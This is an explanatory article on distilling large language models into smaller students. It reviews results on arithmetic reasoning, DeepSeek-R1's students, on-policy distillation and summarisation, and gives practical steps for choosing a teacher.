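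2. **Score the untuned student and the teachers.** All of them should get the same prompt with a few worked examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that distillation usually helped when the teachers were more than 30 points ahead. On three tasks with gaps of 26 to 29 points, the results were unreliable. For example, the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy at counting objects fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher. But these gaps were averages over four students, so the shop should measure the gap for the student it plans to use. On an arithmetic task with an average gap of 28.8 points, the smallest student was 67 points behind, and the best teacher raised its accuracy from 27% to 89%.

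3. **Have two or three teachers answer the same few hundred training messages.** The candidates might be the strongest model the shop can afford, a cheaper one, and a version of the strongest one that writes shorter rationales. The number of correct answers from each is already useful, and a teacher with 1.3 times as many as another will probably produce the better student.

4. **Train a pilot from each teacher and one on labels alone.** Each pilot should use all of its teacher's correct answers and the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes. Three runs per teacher with different seeds are much better than one. On one of Kajitsuka and colleagues' tasks, with a test of about 60 questions, scores from the same recipe had a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

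5. **Compare the pilots with each other and with the untuned student.** The comparison should use the output limit that the shop will set in practice. With a limit of 512 tokens, the short-rationale teacher's 7-billion-parameter student scored 81.0 on BIG-Bench Hard and the long-rationale teacher's scored 78.7.

For the last step, it helps to count only the messages on which two pilots differ. Suppose there are $n$ messages, pilot A alone is right on $b$ of them and pilot B alone is right on $c$. The difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error, if the pilots are really equally good, are

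$$\frac{b - c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

With 500 messages, $b = 40$ and $c = 25$, pilot A is 3 points ahead with a standard error of 1.6 points. A lead of less than two standard errors could well be chance, so the shop should label more messages or take the cheaper teacher. If no pilot clearly beats the untuned student, the shop shouldn't pay for the full training set.

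## How reasoning students compare with their teachers

The gap between a student and its teacher in mathematics depends on the student's size and the difficulty of the problems. On the easier competition problems, students with 7 billion parameters now come within a few points of teachers many times larger. On harder contests, a student with 1.5 billion parameters has closed only about a quarter of the gap.

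### Arithmetic in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, asking models to reason step by step helped only very large ones. Smaller models mostly wrote illogical reasoning, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters became less accurate. Several groups tried to solve this problem by training small models on rationales written by large ones.

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as the teacher. They prompted it to think step by step and kept the solutions that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned smaller GPT-3 models on these solutions to write a rationale followed by the answer, which they call Fine-tune-CoT. In a second version, they sampled 64 different solutions to each question for MultiArith and SVAMP, and 8 for the other tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter student. The untuned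 score is the student's best from three prompts, one of which included worked examples.

| Task | Untuned | Labels only | One rationale per question | Several rationales | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 10.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 11.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 31.9 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 2.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | – | 40.3 |
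| Working out dates | 15.3 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 32.9 | 33.8 | 64.4 | 73.3 | 50.2 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 0.7 | 32.7 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 56.7 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| CommonSenseQA | 24.7 | 76.2 | 56.8 | – | 61.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 54.7 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 53.6 |

With several rationales per question, the student outscored its teacher on five tasks. Four of them (dates, swapped objects, last letters and coins) can be solved by much the same procedure each time, which suits a small model. The comparison also favoured the student in some ways. The teacher received only an instruction, without worked examples, and Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which such examples raised a large model's MultiArith score from 78.7% to 93.0%. Ho and colleagues also used the correct answers to remove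 the teacher's wrong solutions from the student's training data. In many of the data sets the questions share templates, so a random split puts near-copies of training questions in the test set. When Ho and colleagues put different templates in the training and test sets, the students kept a meaningful part of their ability.

On the two common-sense tasks, the student trained only on labels did best and beat the teacher by more than 11 points. Zhu and colleagues later found the same pattern, with rationales helping mainly in mathematics and science. On AddSub, even the student trained on several rationales per question did slightly worse than the untuned model with worked examples in its prompt.

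Generating extra rationales takes more teacher requests but no human work, and it raised the student's MultiArith score by 20 points. Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the teacher's solutions to date problems that reached the right answer, but their tests suggest that such flawed solutions can still help the student.

#### Three results on GSM8K

Three groups tested students on GSM8K's school word problems in this period. The share of the gap closed is measured from the score in the "Before" column.

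| Student | Before | After | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion (Ho and colleagues) | 2.5 | 6.8 | 40.3 | 11% |
| T5, 11 billion (Magister and colleagues) | 8.1 | 22.0 | 56.9 | 28% |
| FlanT5, 11 billion (Fu and colleagues) | 16.1 | 27.1 | 63.1 | 23% |
| FlanT5, 250 million (Fu and colleagues) | 3.0 | 13.4 | 63.1 | 17% |

The T5 result comes from *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022), which used PaLM as the teacher. The paper describes the 8.1% baseline in one place as a model trained on the answers and in another as an untuned model. The first description is more likely to be right, because the paper lists 6,725 training examples beside that score. If so, the 28% is the gain over label-only training, and there is no untuned score to compare with.

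Many of the student's mistakes were arithmetic errors. Magister and colleagues used a program to recalculate each equation in its solutions and carry the corrected result forward, so that "5 + 5 = 11, 11 × 2 = 22" became "5 + 5 = 10, 10 × 2 = 20". This raised the student's score from 22.0% to 38.2%, but the teacher's only from 56.9% to 58.6%. Giving the student a calculator can therefore help a lot on tasks that involve calculation.

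The teacher was also given the correct answer before it wrote each rationale. This raised the share of GSM8K problems with a usable rationale from 60% to 79%, mostly because the teacher fixed a missing or wrong step. Rationales from PaLM worked slightly better than the human-written ones that come with GSM8K (22.0% against 19.9%). On StrategyQA, where questions need facts as well as reasoning, human rationales worked best (72.0%), followed by labels alone (68.1%) and PaLM's rationales (67.2%).

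#### Gaining arithmetic and losing the rest

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, measured what a student model loses when it specializes. They asked a GPT-3.5 model for 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K questions and kept the roughly 130,000 correct ones. The students were FlanT5 models, versions of T5 already trained to follow many kinds of instruction.

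The students' arithmetic improved by about 10 points on average, but they lost most of their general ability. Before training on arithmetic, the 11-billion-parameter student answered 41.8% of BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly when it reasoned first, and afterward it answered none correctly. When it answered without reasoning, its score fell from 47.4% to 19.6%. The smaller students lost just as much. These scores collapsed at the very start of training, while arithmetic improved gradually.

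Small models can learn these abilities, since Kajitsuka and colleagues' students improved on BIG-Bench Hard when trained on it. The students had lost the abilities through training on one subject. A shop that uses its student only to sort messages can accept this loss, but it can't expect the same student to write replies too. The format of the training data also matters. When Fu and colleagues trained a student on questions without worked examples, it gradually lost the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. A student trained with worked examples in the input could handle prompts with or without them.

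Fu and colleagues also had the teacher's probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each position, which OpenAI's service returned at the time. The student learned faster when trained on these probabilities than on the text alone, but its final accuracy was about the same.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The company then fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 of R1's outputs, without using reinforcement learning on the smaller models (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

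The table gives their accuracy on four tests. AIME 2024 is a contest of 30 problems for strong American school students, MATH-500 is a sample of easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming tasks. The "vote" column gives the accuracy of each model's most common answer over repeated attempts, 64 for the students.

| Model (billions of parameters) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
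|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student (1.5) | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student (7) | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student (8) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student (14) | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student (32) | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student (70) | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (671) | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

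DeepSeek emphasised that its smallest student beat GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model of the time, on both mathematics tests (28.9 against 9.3 on AIME). But GPT-4o scored far higher than the student on GPQA (49.9) and LiveCodeBench (32.9). The student had learned to reason through contest mathematics problems without gaining the larger model's knowledge of science.

DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the students' scores before tuning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) has scores for the two smallest untuned models, which *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) identifies as versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a model already specialised in mathematics. The tuned students' scores below also come from *A Sober Look* and are close to those DeepSeek reported. The teacher's scores come from DeepSeek.

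| Student and test | Untuned | Distilled | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 51.7 | 84.9 | 97.3 | 73% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 90% |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 79.8 | 25% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 20.7 | 52.3 | 79.8 | 53% |

These shares depend heavily on the baseline. Qwen also publishes an instruction-tuned version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scores 74.7 on MATH-500. Measured from that score, distillation closed 45% of the gap instead of 73%.

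AIME scores are also very noisy, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 18.3 to 36.7 for the smallest student across 16 random seeds, so a five-point difference between two students on a single AIME run is very weak evidence that one is better.

#### What limited these students

Training on R1's text left the students room to improve without becoming larger. Other developers applied reinforcement learning to the finished students, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists the results. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score rose from 28.9 to 43.1, the 7-billion one's from 55.5 to 69.8, and the 32-billion one's from 72.6 to 79.7, level with R1.

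DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0 on AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6.

The amount of training text mattered most for small students. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares R1's students with Qwen2.5 models trained on s1K, a curated set of about 1,000 long solutions. On MATH, R1's student scored 91.4 and the s1K model 87.0 at 32 billion parameters, while at 1.5 billion they scored 81.8 and 42.6. On AIME, R1's students led at both sizes, by 47 points for the larger models. The 1.5-billion comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data volume, because R1's student started from a specialised mathematics model and the other from a general one.

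Voting brought the students much closer to the teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student rose from 55.5 to 83.3 on AIME, above R1's score with a single answer, though R1 with voting reached 86.7. Many of the student's mistakes are therefore random, and the correct answer is often its most common one. But generating 64 long answers to every question for the vote uses up much of the saving from running a small model.

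Later students are stronger. Lu reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on AIME 2024, higher than the original R1's score.

### Small reasoning students in 2026

Many small models are now good at mathematics before any task-specific distillation, so distillation adds less than it did in 2025. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows this by including untuned scores for three students of Qwen3-32B.

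Their paper addresses a weakness of the usual method. Developers keep only the solutions that reach the right answer, so they lose the problems that the teacher never solves, and these are the hardest. Even with 64 attempts per problem, Qwen3-32B found no correct solution to about 13% of the hard AIME 2025 problems. HEAL recovers such problems by giving the teacher the answer:

1. The teacher attempts each training problem 30 times without help. If fewer than 15 attempts succeed, it writes another 30 solutions with the correct answer in its prompt.
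2. If at most one of the unaided attempts succeeded, a program examines failed attempts. In the first third of each one, it finds the step at which the teacher's uncertainty about the next token rose most. It keeps the text before that step, and the teacher continues from there, again with the answer in its prompt.
3. A teacher that has the answer sometimes jumps straight to it. A filter scores each aided solution for sudden jumps of this kind and removes the worst 20%.
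4. The student trains on the unaided solutions first. The solutions written with the answer in the prompt join the training set next, and the repaired attempts come last.

All the training used only 919 old AIME problems and about 9,400 solutions. "Ordinary" in the table means training on the correct solutions from 30 unaided attempts. The average covers AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GPQA.

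| Student | Average: untuned | Ordinary | HEAL | AIME 2024: untuned | Ordinary | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.1 | 35.2 | 42.6 | 7.9 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it (about 4 billion) | 60.9 | 63.1 | 66.5 | 59.4 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.6 | 49.3 | 58.9 | 19.2 | 32.9 | 54.0 |

HEAL beat ordinary distillation for every student, and extra teacher text did not explain the gain for the 14-billion-parameter student. When Zhang and colleagues used the same number of teacher attempts to generate ordinary solutions, up to 260 for the hardest problems, that student averaged 51.1, compared with 58.9 with HEAL.

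But the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The untuned Gemma model, released by Google in 2026, averaged 60.9, higher than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after HEAL. After HEAL, Gemma's AIME 2024 score rose from 59.4 to 70.8, close to the 72.6 of R1's 32-billion-parameter student. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 39.6 to only 46.0. The 2025 contest may be harder, or the older problems may have been in the model's original training data. Zhang and colleagues don't give the teacher's scores on the five tests, so the share of the gap that the students closed is unknown.

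Distillation is much less reliable for the very smallest models. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions to between 1,000 and 2,300 MATH problems. The teachers ranged from reasoning models to models that answered briefly, with mixtures in between. In 41 of 54 combinations of teacher and student, the student scored lower than it had before distillation. Many answers from students of teachers that wrote long answers hit the length limit before they finished, but even students of the briefest teachers got worse in six of nine cases. Kim and colleagues wanted to study how students store what they learn, not to get the best scores, and they trained only a small set of added parameters on little data. Their result still agrees with Kajitsuka and colleagues' finding that distillation on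 mathematics often makes small Qwen models worse.

### Why the gap can grow with the length of the solution

R1's smallest student scored 13 points below its teacher on MATH-500 and 51 points below it on AIME. The gap can grow this way partly because small differences in reliability compound over a long solution.

Suppose a solution needs $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

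$$P = p^n$$

Take a teacher that gets 99.8% of steps right and a student that gets 98% right:

| Steps | Teacher | Student | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 16 |
| 50 | 90% | 36% | 54 |
| 100 | 82% | 13% | 69 |
| 200 | 67% | 2% | 65 |

On a five-step task the student does almost as well as the teacher, although it makes ten times as many mistakes per step. At 50 steps it fails most of the time. The accuracy gap in percentage points is widest at about 127 steps, then narrows because the teacher also starts to fail often. A student that sorts the shop's messages reasons for only a sentence or two, so this effect hardly matters there. A developer can learn little from short problems about how a student will do on long ones.

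Real solutions depart from this calculation in both directions. Magister and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter student to join the last letters of two words, using rationales from a fixed template. Given three or four words, it got none right. PaLM, with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four. If each extra word only added one more chance of error, its score on three words would imply about 93% on four. The student evidently learned a procedure for two words and could not extend it, so accumulated errors do not explain its failure either.

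AIME problems also often need an idea that the student doesn't have, and avoiding mistakes at each step won't provide it. Accumulating errors could therefore explain why the gap between student and teacher is wider on AIME than on MATH-500, but the wider gap doesn't prove that they do.

#### What self-correction changes

The calculation assumes that a mistake is final, but reasoning models can go back and fix one. During its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 learned to spend extra tokens checking its steps and trying another approach when one failed. If a model makes a mistake at a step with probability $e$ and later catches it with probability $c$, only the uncaught mistakes count:

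$$P = \big(1 - e(1-c)\big)^n$$

For the student above, $e$ is 2%. Over 50 steps, it succeeds 36% of the time if it never catches a mistake, about 60% if it catches half of them, and 90% if it catches nine in ten. In the last case it is as reliable as a teacher that makes a tenth as many mistakes and never checks its work.

When a model corrects itself as it reasons, a longer solution can be better. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 also used more tokens on harder problems, with over 18,000 on the hardest.

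A student learns to write "wait" and start again by imitating its teacher's text, but this helps only if the student detects real mistakes. Li, Yue and colleagues trained small students that picked up such words from long rationales and did worse. The teacher's text also gives a student little practice at recovering from the student's own mistakes.

### On-policy distillation

One solution is to let the student write the training text and have the teacher correct it. Researchers call this *on-policy distillation*, because the text comes from the model in training (its "policy"), whereas ordinary distillation uses text from the teacher. Lu, who works at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a simple version:

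1. The student writes an answer to a training question.
2. The teacher reads the question and the student's answer. For each token, it computes the probability that it would have written that token at that point. It doesn't write anything itself.
3. A program compares this with the student's own probability for the same token and gives the token a score.
4. Training makes tokens with low scores less likely. The student then answers more questions, and the process repeats.

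If the student's answer is $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the score of each token is

$$\text{score}_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})$$

Each probability also depends on the question, which the formula leaves out. The score is zero if the two models agree and strongly negative if the student gave a high probability to something the teacher gives a very low one. Averaging the score over the student's answers and reversing the sign gives the *reverse KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Training reduces this difference.

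Suppose the student writes "5 + 5 = 11, 11 × 2 = 22". The student gives "11" a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 0.1%, so its score is $\ln(0.001/0.4)$, or about −6. After "11 × 2 =", both models give "22" a probability of 99%, so its score is about zero. Training therefore corrects the addition and leaves the multiplication alone, even though the final answer is wrong.

Lu gives a real example of this, a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan whose answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as a plain arithmetic problem. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed from it. Reinforcement learning would only have marked the whole answer wrong.

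#### Why the method needs the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary distillation needs only the teacher's text, but here the teacher must assign probabilities to text it did not write. A service that returns only its own answers can't do this. OpenAI's lists of up to 20 likely tokens don't solve the problem, because they cover the tokens of the model's own output, and the student's mistake may not be among them. The two models must also split text into the same tokens, unless the developer uses a method such as CSD to match their tokens. Most developers therefore need a teacher with downloadable weights.

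On-policy distillation needs little information at each position. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) got about the same results from scoring only the student's chosen token as from scoring the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. The only clearly worse choice was to always compare the models on the student's single most likely token.

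#### What Thinking Machines measured

Lu's student was Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model with no instruction training. Lu first trained it by ordinary distillation on 400,000 solutions from QwQ-32B, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. Lu extrapolated from the earlier part of the curve that continuing with ordinary distillation would have taken about 2 million solutions in total to reach 70%. The table gives computing costs in units of $10^{20}$ operations. The costs published for 2 million solutions match the 1.6 million beyond the first 400,000, so the table lists them as the costs of those 1.6 million.

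| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's computing | Student's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage: 400,000 teacher solutions | 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Then 1.6 million more (extrapolated) | about 70% | 34 | 15 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The step from 60% to 70% takes about 1.7 units of compute with on-policy distillation. The ordinary method takes 15 if the teacher's solutions already exist and 49 if the developer has to generate them, so Lu reports savings of 9 to 30 times. With the shared first stage included, the saving is 3.4 times if the solutions already exist and 4.4 times if they don't. Lu calculated the teacher's compute as if it had 32 billion parameters, but the teacher actually used was Qwen3-8B, which gave slightly better results, so on-policy distillation used less compute than the table shows. Lu doesn't give the AIME score of the teacher or the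 untuned student, so the share of the gap closed is unknown here too.

The Qwen team's experiment, which Lu set out to reproduce, compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation without extrapolation. A student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

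In another test, Lu trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning and used the result as the teacher for the original model. The student matched the teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning had taken, with 50 to 100 times less computing. This saves computing overall only when a good teacher already exists, because otherwise the reinforcement learning has to be done first. The student came close to this teacher even when it trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single mathematics problem. Repeating the problem did not just make it memorise the answer, because it was learning how the teacher proceeds at each token.

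On-policy distillation can also repair some of the damage that Fu and colleagues found. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training gave scores of 36% and 79%. Lu then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%. Developers can use this method to restore a student's lost general abilities if they have the untuned student's weights.

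#### Where it fails

A stronger teacher doesn't always help. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers in turn. When the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the same model improved by reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. When the teacher was R1's slightly stronger 7-billion-parameter student, it didn't improve.

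They then made JustRL-1.5B the student and the 7-billion-parameter model the teacher. Although the teacher scored slightly higher, the student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. Using the original 1.5-billion-parameter model as the teacher had almost the same effect. Li, Zuo and colleagues infer that the 7-billion and 1.5-billion models, both trained on R1's text, make nearly the same choices at each token. The student therefore learns nothing new from the larger model in this form of training, even though the larger model scores higher.

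A teacher with a very different style of reasoning can also fail, because the student's text is unfamiliar to the teacher. Starting with ordinary distillation helps in that case. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 of the teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation, and it did clearly better than a student trained with on-policy distillation alone. Lu also began with ordinary distillation.

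Training students on long answers remains difficult. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried limits from 500 to 15,000 tokens on the length of the student's training answers, and limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. With limits of 10,000 or more, training became unstable in its later stages. The instability began at the ends of the answers, where the student's text differed most from what the teacher would write, and then spread towards the beginning.

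The researchers also cut off student answers of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued on its own. After 16,000 tokens, the gain was only 2 points. In many answers that long, the student had probably already gone wrong, so the figures may exaggerate the problem for typical answers. A developer can avoid the instability by capping training answers at a few thousand tokens, but the student then gets no practice on the long solutions where small models fall furthest behind.

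## How summarisation students compare with their teachers

A news article can have many good summaries, so any comparison of a summarisation student with its teacher depends heavily on the scoring method. On the most common measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary, small students often beat large teachers, mainly because they have learned how one data set's summaries are written. On measures of content, some students cover more of the key points than their teachers do, and others invent details when the source is short.

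### How ROUGE works and where it fails

ROUGE compares a summary with a *reference*, which is usually a summary written by a person. *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of the recent conference papers on summarisation that it surveyed. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Papers usually report an F1 score, multiplied by 100:

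$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{2 \times \text{shared } n\text{-word sequences}}{n\text{-word sequences in the summary} + n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Some papers report only the share of the reference that the summary contains. As *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out, this version may not penalise a summary for being too long.

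Suppose the online shop wants a one-line summary of each complaint, and an employee summarises the kettle message as "Customer charged twice for one kettle and wants a refund". Three models might write the following:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer charged twice for one kettle and wants a replacement | 90 | 89 | The customer did not ask for a replacement |
| Customer charged twice for one kettle | 75 | 71 | The request is missing |
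| Buyer paid double for a kettle, asks for the difference back | 29 | 0 | None |

The first summary contains a *fabrication*, a statement that the source does not support. The second has an *omission*, meaning that it leaves out an important point. Both score far above the third, which is correct but uses different words. A fabrication can be more harmful than an omission because the reader has no reason to doubt it, but here it lowers the score by only one word out of ten.

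Human summaries also score low against one another. *References Matter* took three collections with several human summaries per document and scored each summary against the others, and the average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100. On a set of news articles, the best and worst human summaries of the same article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, while the summaries from all the models tested were less than 20 points apart.

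The choice of reference can determine which model appears better. The researchers ranked the same systems 100 times, each time picking one human reference per article at random. On two of the three collections, the ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly or moderately with each other. Three master's students also rated summaries by four large models, and their ratings had little or no correlation with ROUGE or the other automatic scores tested.

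### TriSum and the style of the data set

*TriSum* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied rationale distillation to summarisation, using rationales made of aspects and triples. An *aspect* is a few words naming a topic in the document, such as "rising sea levels". A *triple* is a fact reduced to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "cats, eat, fish". The teacher was GPT-3.5 and the student was BART, a model with roughly 400 million parameters that other researchers had already trained to summarise news.

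From a document and its reference summary, GPT-3.5 first generates the aspects, the triples and its own summary. It does this 15 times for each article in CNN/DailyMail, a large set of news articles with short highlights, and eight times for each document in the other two data sets.

A program then picks the best of these candidates. Write $D$ for the document, $S$ for the candidate's summary, $S_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, $A$ for the aspects and $R$ for the whole rationale. The score is

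$$\text{sim}(S, S_{\text{ref}}) + 0.6\,\text{sim}(S, R) + 1.5\,\big[\text{KL}(D \,\|\, A) - 2.3\,\text{KL}(D \,\|\, R)\big]$$

The function sim measures similarity of meaning. The second term guards against a teacher that just repeats the reference it was shown, because such a summary may have little to do with the rationale. For the last part, a topic model describes each text as a mixture of topics, and KL is small when two mixtures are alike. A candidate scores well on this part if its rationale covers the same topics as the document, and covers them better than its aspects alone do.

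Finally, BART trains in stages:

1. It learns to extract aspects, extract triples and write summaries as separate tasks.
2. It practises all three together. At first it works from the teacher's aspects and triples, and later from its own.
3. It learns to write the rationale and the summary in one go.

Switching to its own aspects and triples lets the student practise working from its own rationales, which the single-sequence method described earlier does not. The earlier stages also mattered, since the student did worse than ordinary BART when Jiang and colleagues went straight to the last one.

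The table gives ROUGE-1 scores. XSum has news articles with one-sentence summaries, and ClinicalTrial has descriptions of medical trials.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | ClinicalTrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt only (the teacher) | 37.4 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| BART, trained on the reference summaries | 44.0 | 45.4 | 43.5 |
| BART after TriSum | 45.7 | 47.3 | 45.3 |
| GPT-3.5, given the TriSum student's rationale | 46.7 | 34.4 | 44.6 |

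The student scored 8 to 21 points higher than its teacher, but most of that lead did not come from distillation. Plain BART already outscored GPT-3.5 on all three data sets, by 6.6 points on CNN/DailyMail and almost 19 on XSum. BART had learned the length, wording and choice of facts of the reference summaries by training on hundreds of thousands of them, whereas GPT-3.5 had only a prompt. The teacher's rationales added just under two points on each data set, as the difference between the second and third rows shows.

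The share of the gap closed is meaningless when the teacher scores below the student's starting score. On CNN/DailyMail, the student improved from 44.0 to 45.7 but the teacher scored only 37.4, so the formula gives (45.7 − 44.0) / (37.4 − 44.0), or −26%.

The last row of the table supports this reading. With the student's aspects and triples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 gained more than nine points on CNN/DailyMail without training and overtook the student. This rationale indicated which facts the data set's summaries tend to include. Even without the rationale, GPT-3.5 and plain BART were almost level on that data set in BERTScore (87.7 and 88.0), which compares meaning instead of words.

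According to *LLM-ReSum* (2026), people substantially prefer summaries from prompted models such as GPT-3 to those from earlier fine-tuned models, even though the fine-tuned models score much higher on ROUGE. A student that beats its teacher on ROUGE may therefore produce summaries that people like less.

The same caution applies to reports of how much ROUGE a student "retains". *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) compares a 300-million-parameter student with a 966-million-parameter teacher. The student's ROUGE-L was 78% of the teacher's in Persian, 83% in Hindi and 122% in Pashto. Without an untuned baseline or readers' ratings, these percentages can't show how much the student learned from the teacher, or whether the Pashto student writes better summaries than its teacher.

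### Training on the teacher's own summaries

TriSum's student learned to write the data set's summaries, guided by the teacher's rationale. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) replaced the data set's summaries with ones written by a large model. Earlier studies had found that people prefer GPT-3.5's summaries to the references in CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so a student trained on those references was learning from summaries that people liked less.

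They trained BART in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on a large model's summaries. The other added a lesson in telling good summaries from bad ones. The student produces several candidate summaries of an article, a large model ranks them, and training adds a penalty if the student considers a worse summary nearly as likely as a better one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; \log p(S_j \mid D) - \log p(S_i \mid D) + \log 2(j-i)\big)$$

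$S_1$ is the best candidate. The penalty for a pair disappears once the better summary is twice as likely as the one ranked just below it, or four times as likely as the one two places below. For the student trained on Llama-2's summaries, a program ranked the candidates by how closely their content matched Llama-2's summary.

The researchers themselves then compared the students' summaries of 50 news articles with GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 is a common point of comparison here, since the students in the table learned mainly from other sources. A tie counts for both the student and GPT-3.5.

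| How BART was trained | Student as good or better | GPT-3.5 as good or better |
|---|---|---|
| On the data set's references | 2 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| On GPT-4's summaries | 18 | 35 |
| On 280,000 summaries from Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 18 | 38 |
| On Llama-2's summaries, plus ranking | 25 | 28 |

With better training text, the same small model went from almost never matching GPT-3.5 to matching it half the time. That improvement is clear, but the smaller differences are not. The researchers judged their own models, in random order, and agreed with one another only 55% of the time. They preferred the GPT-4 student with ranking to the one without by 39 to 17, but paid crowdworkers, who compared each student with GPT-3.5 on 100 articles, saw no benefit from ranking (39 wins with it and 41 without). GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the best student to GPT-3.5, but the human comparison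 did not support this. Liu, Shi and colleagues did not rate factual accuracy separately because errors are rare in this data set and measuring them would have required many more articles.

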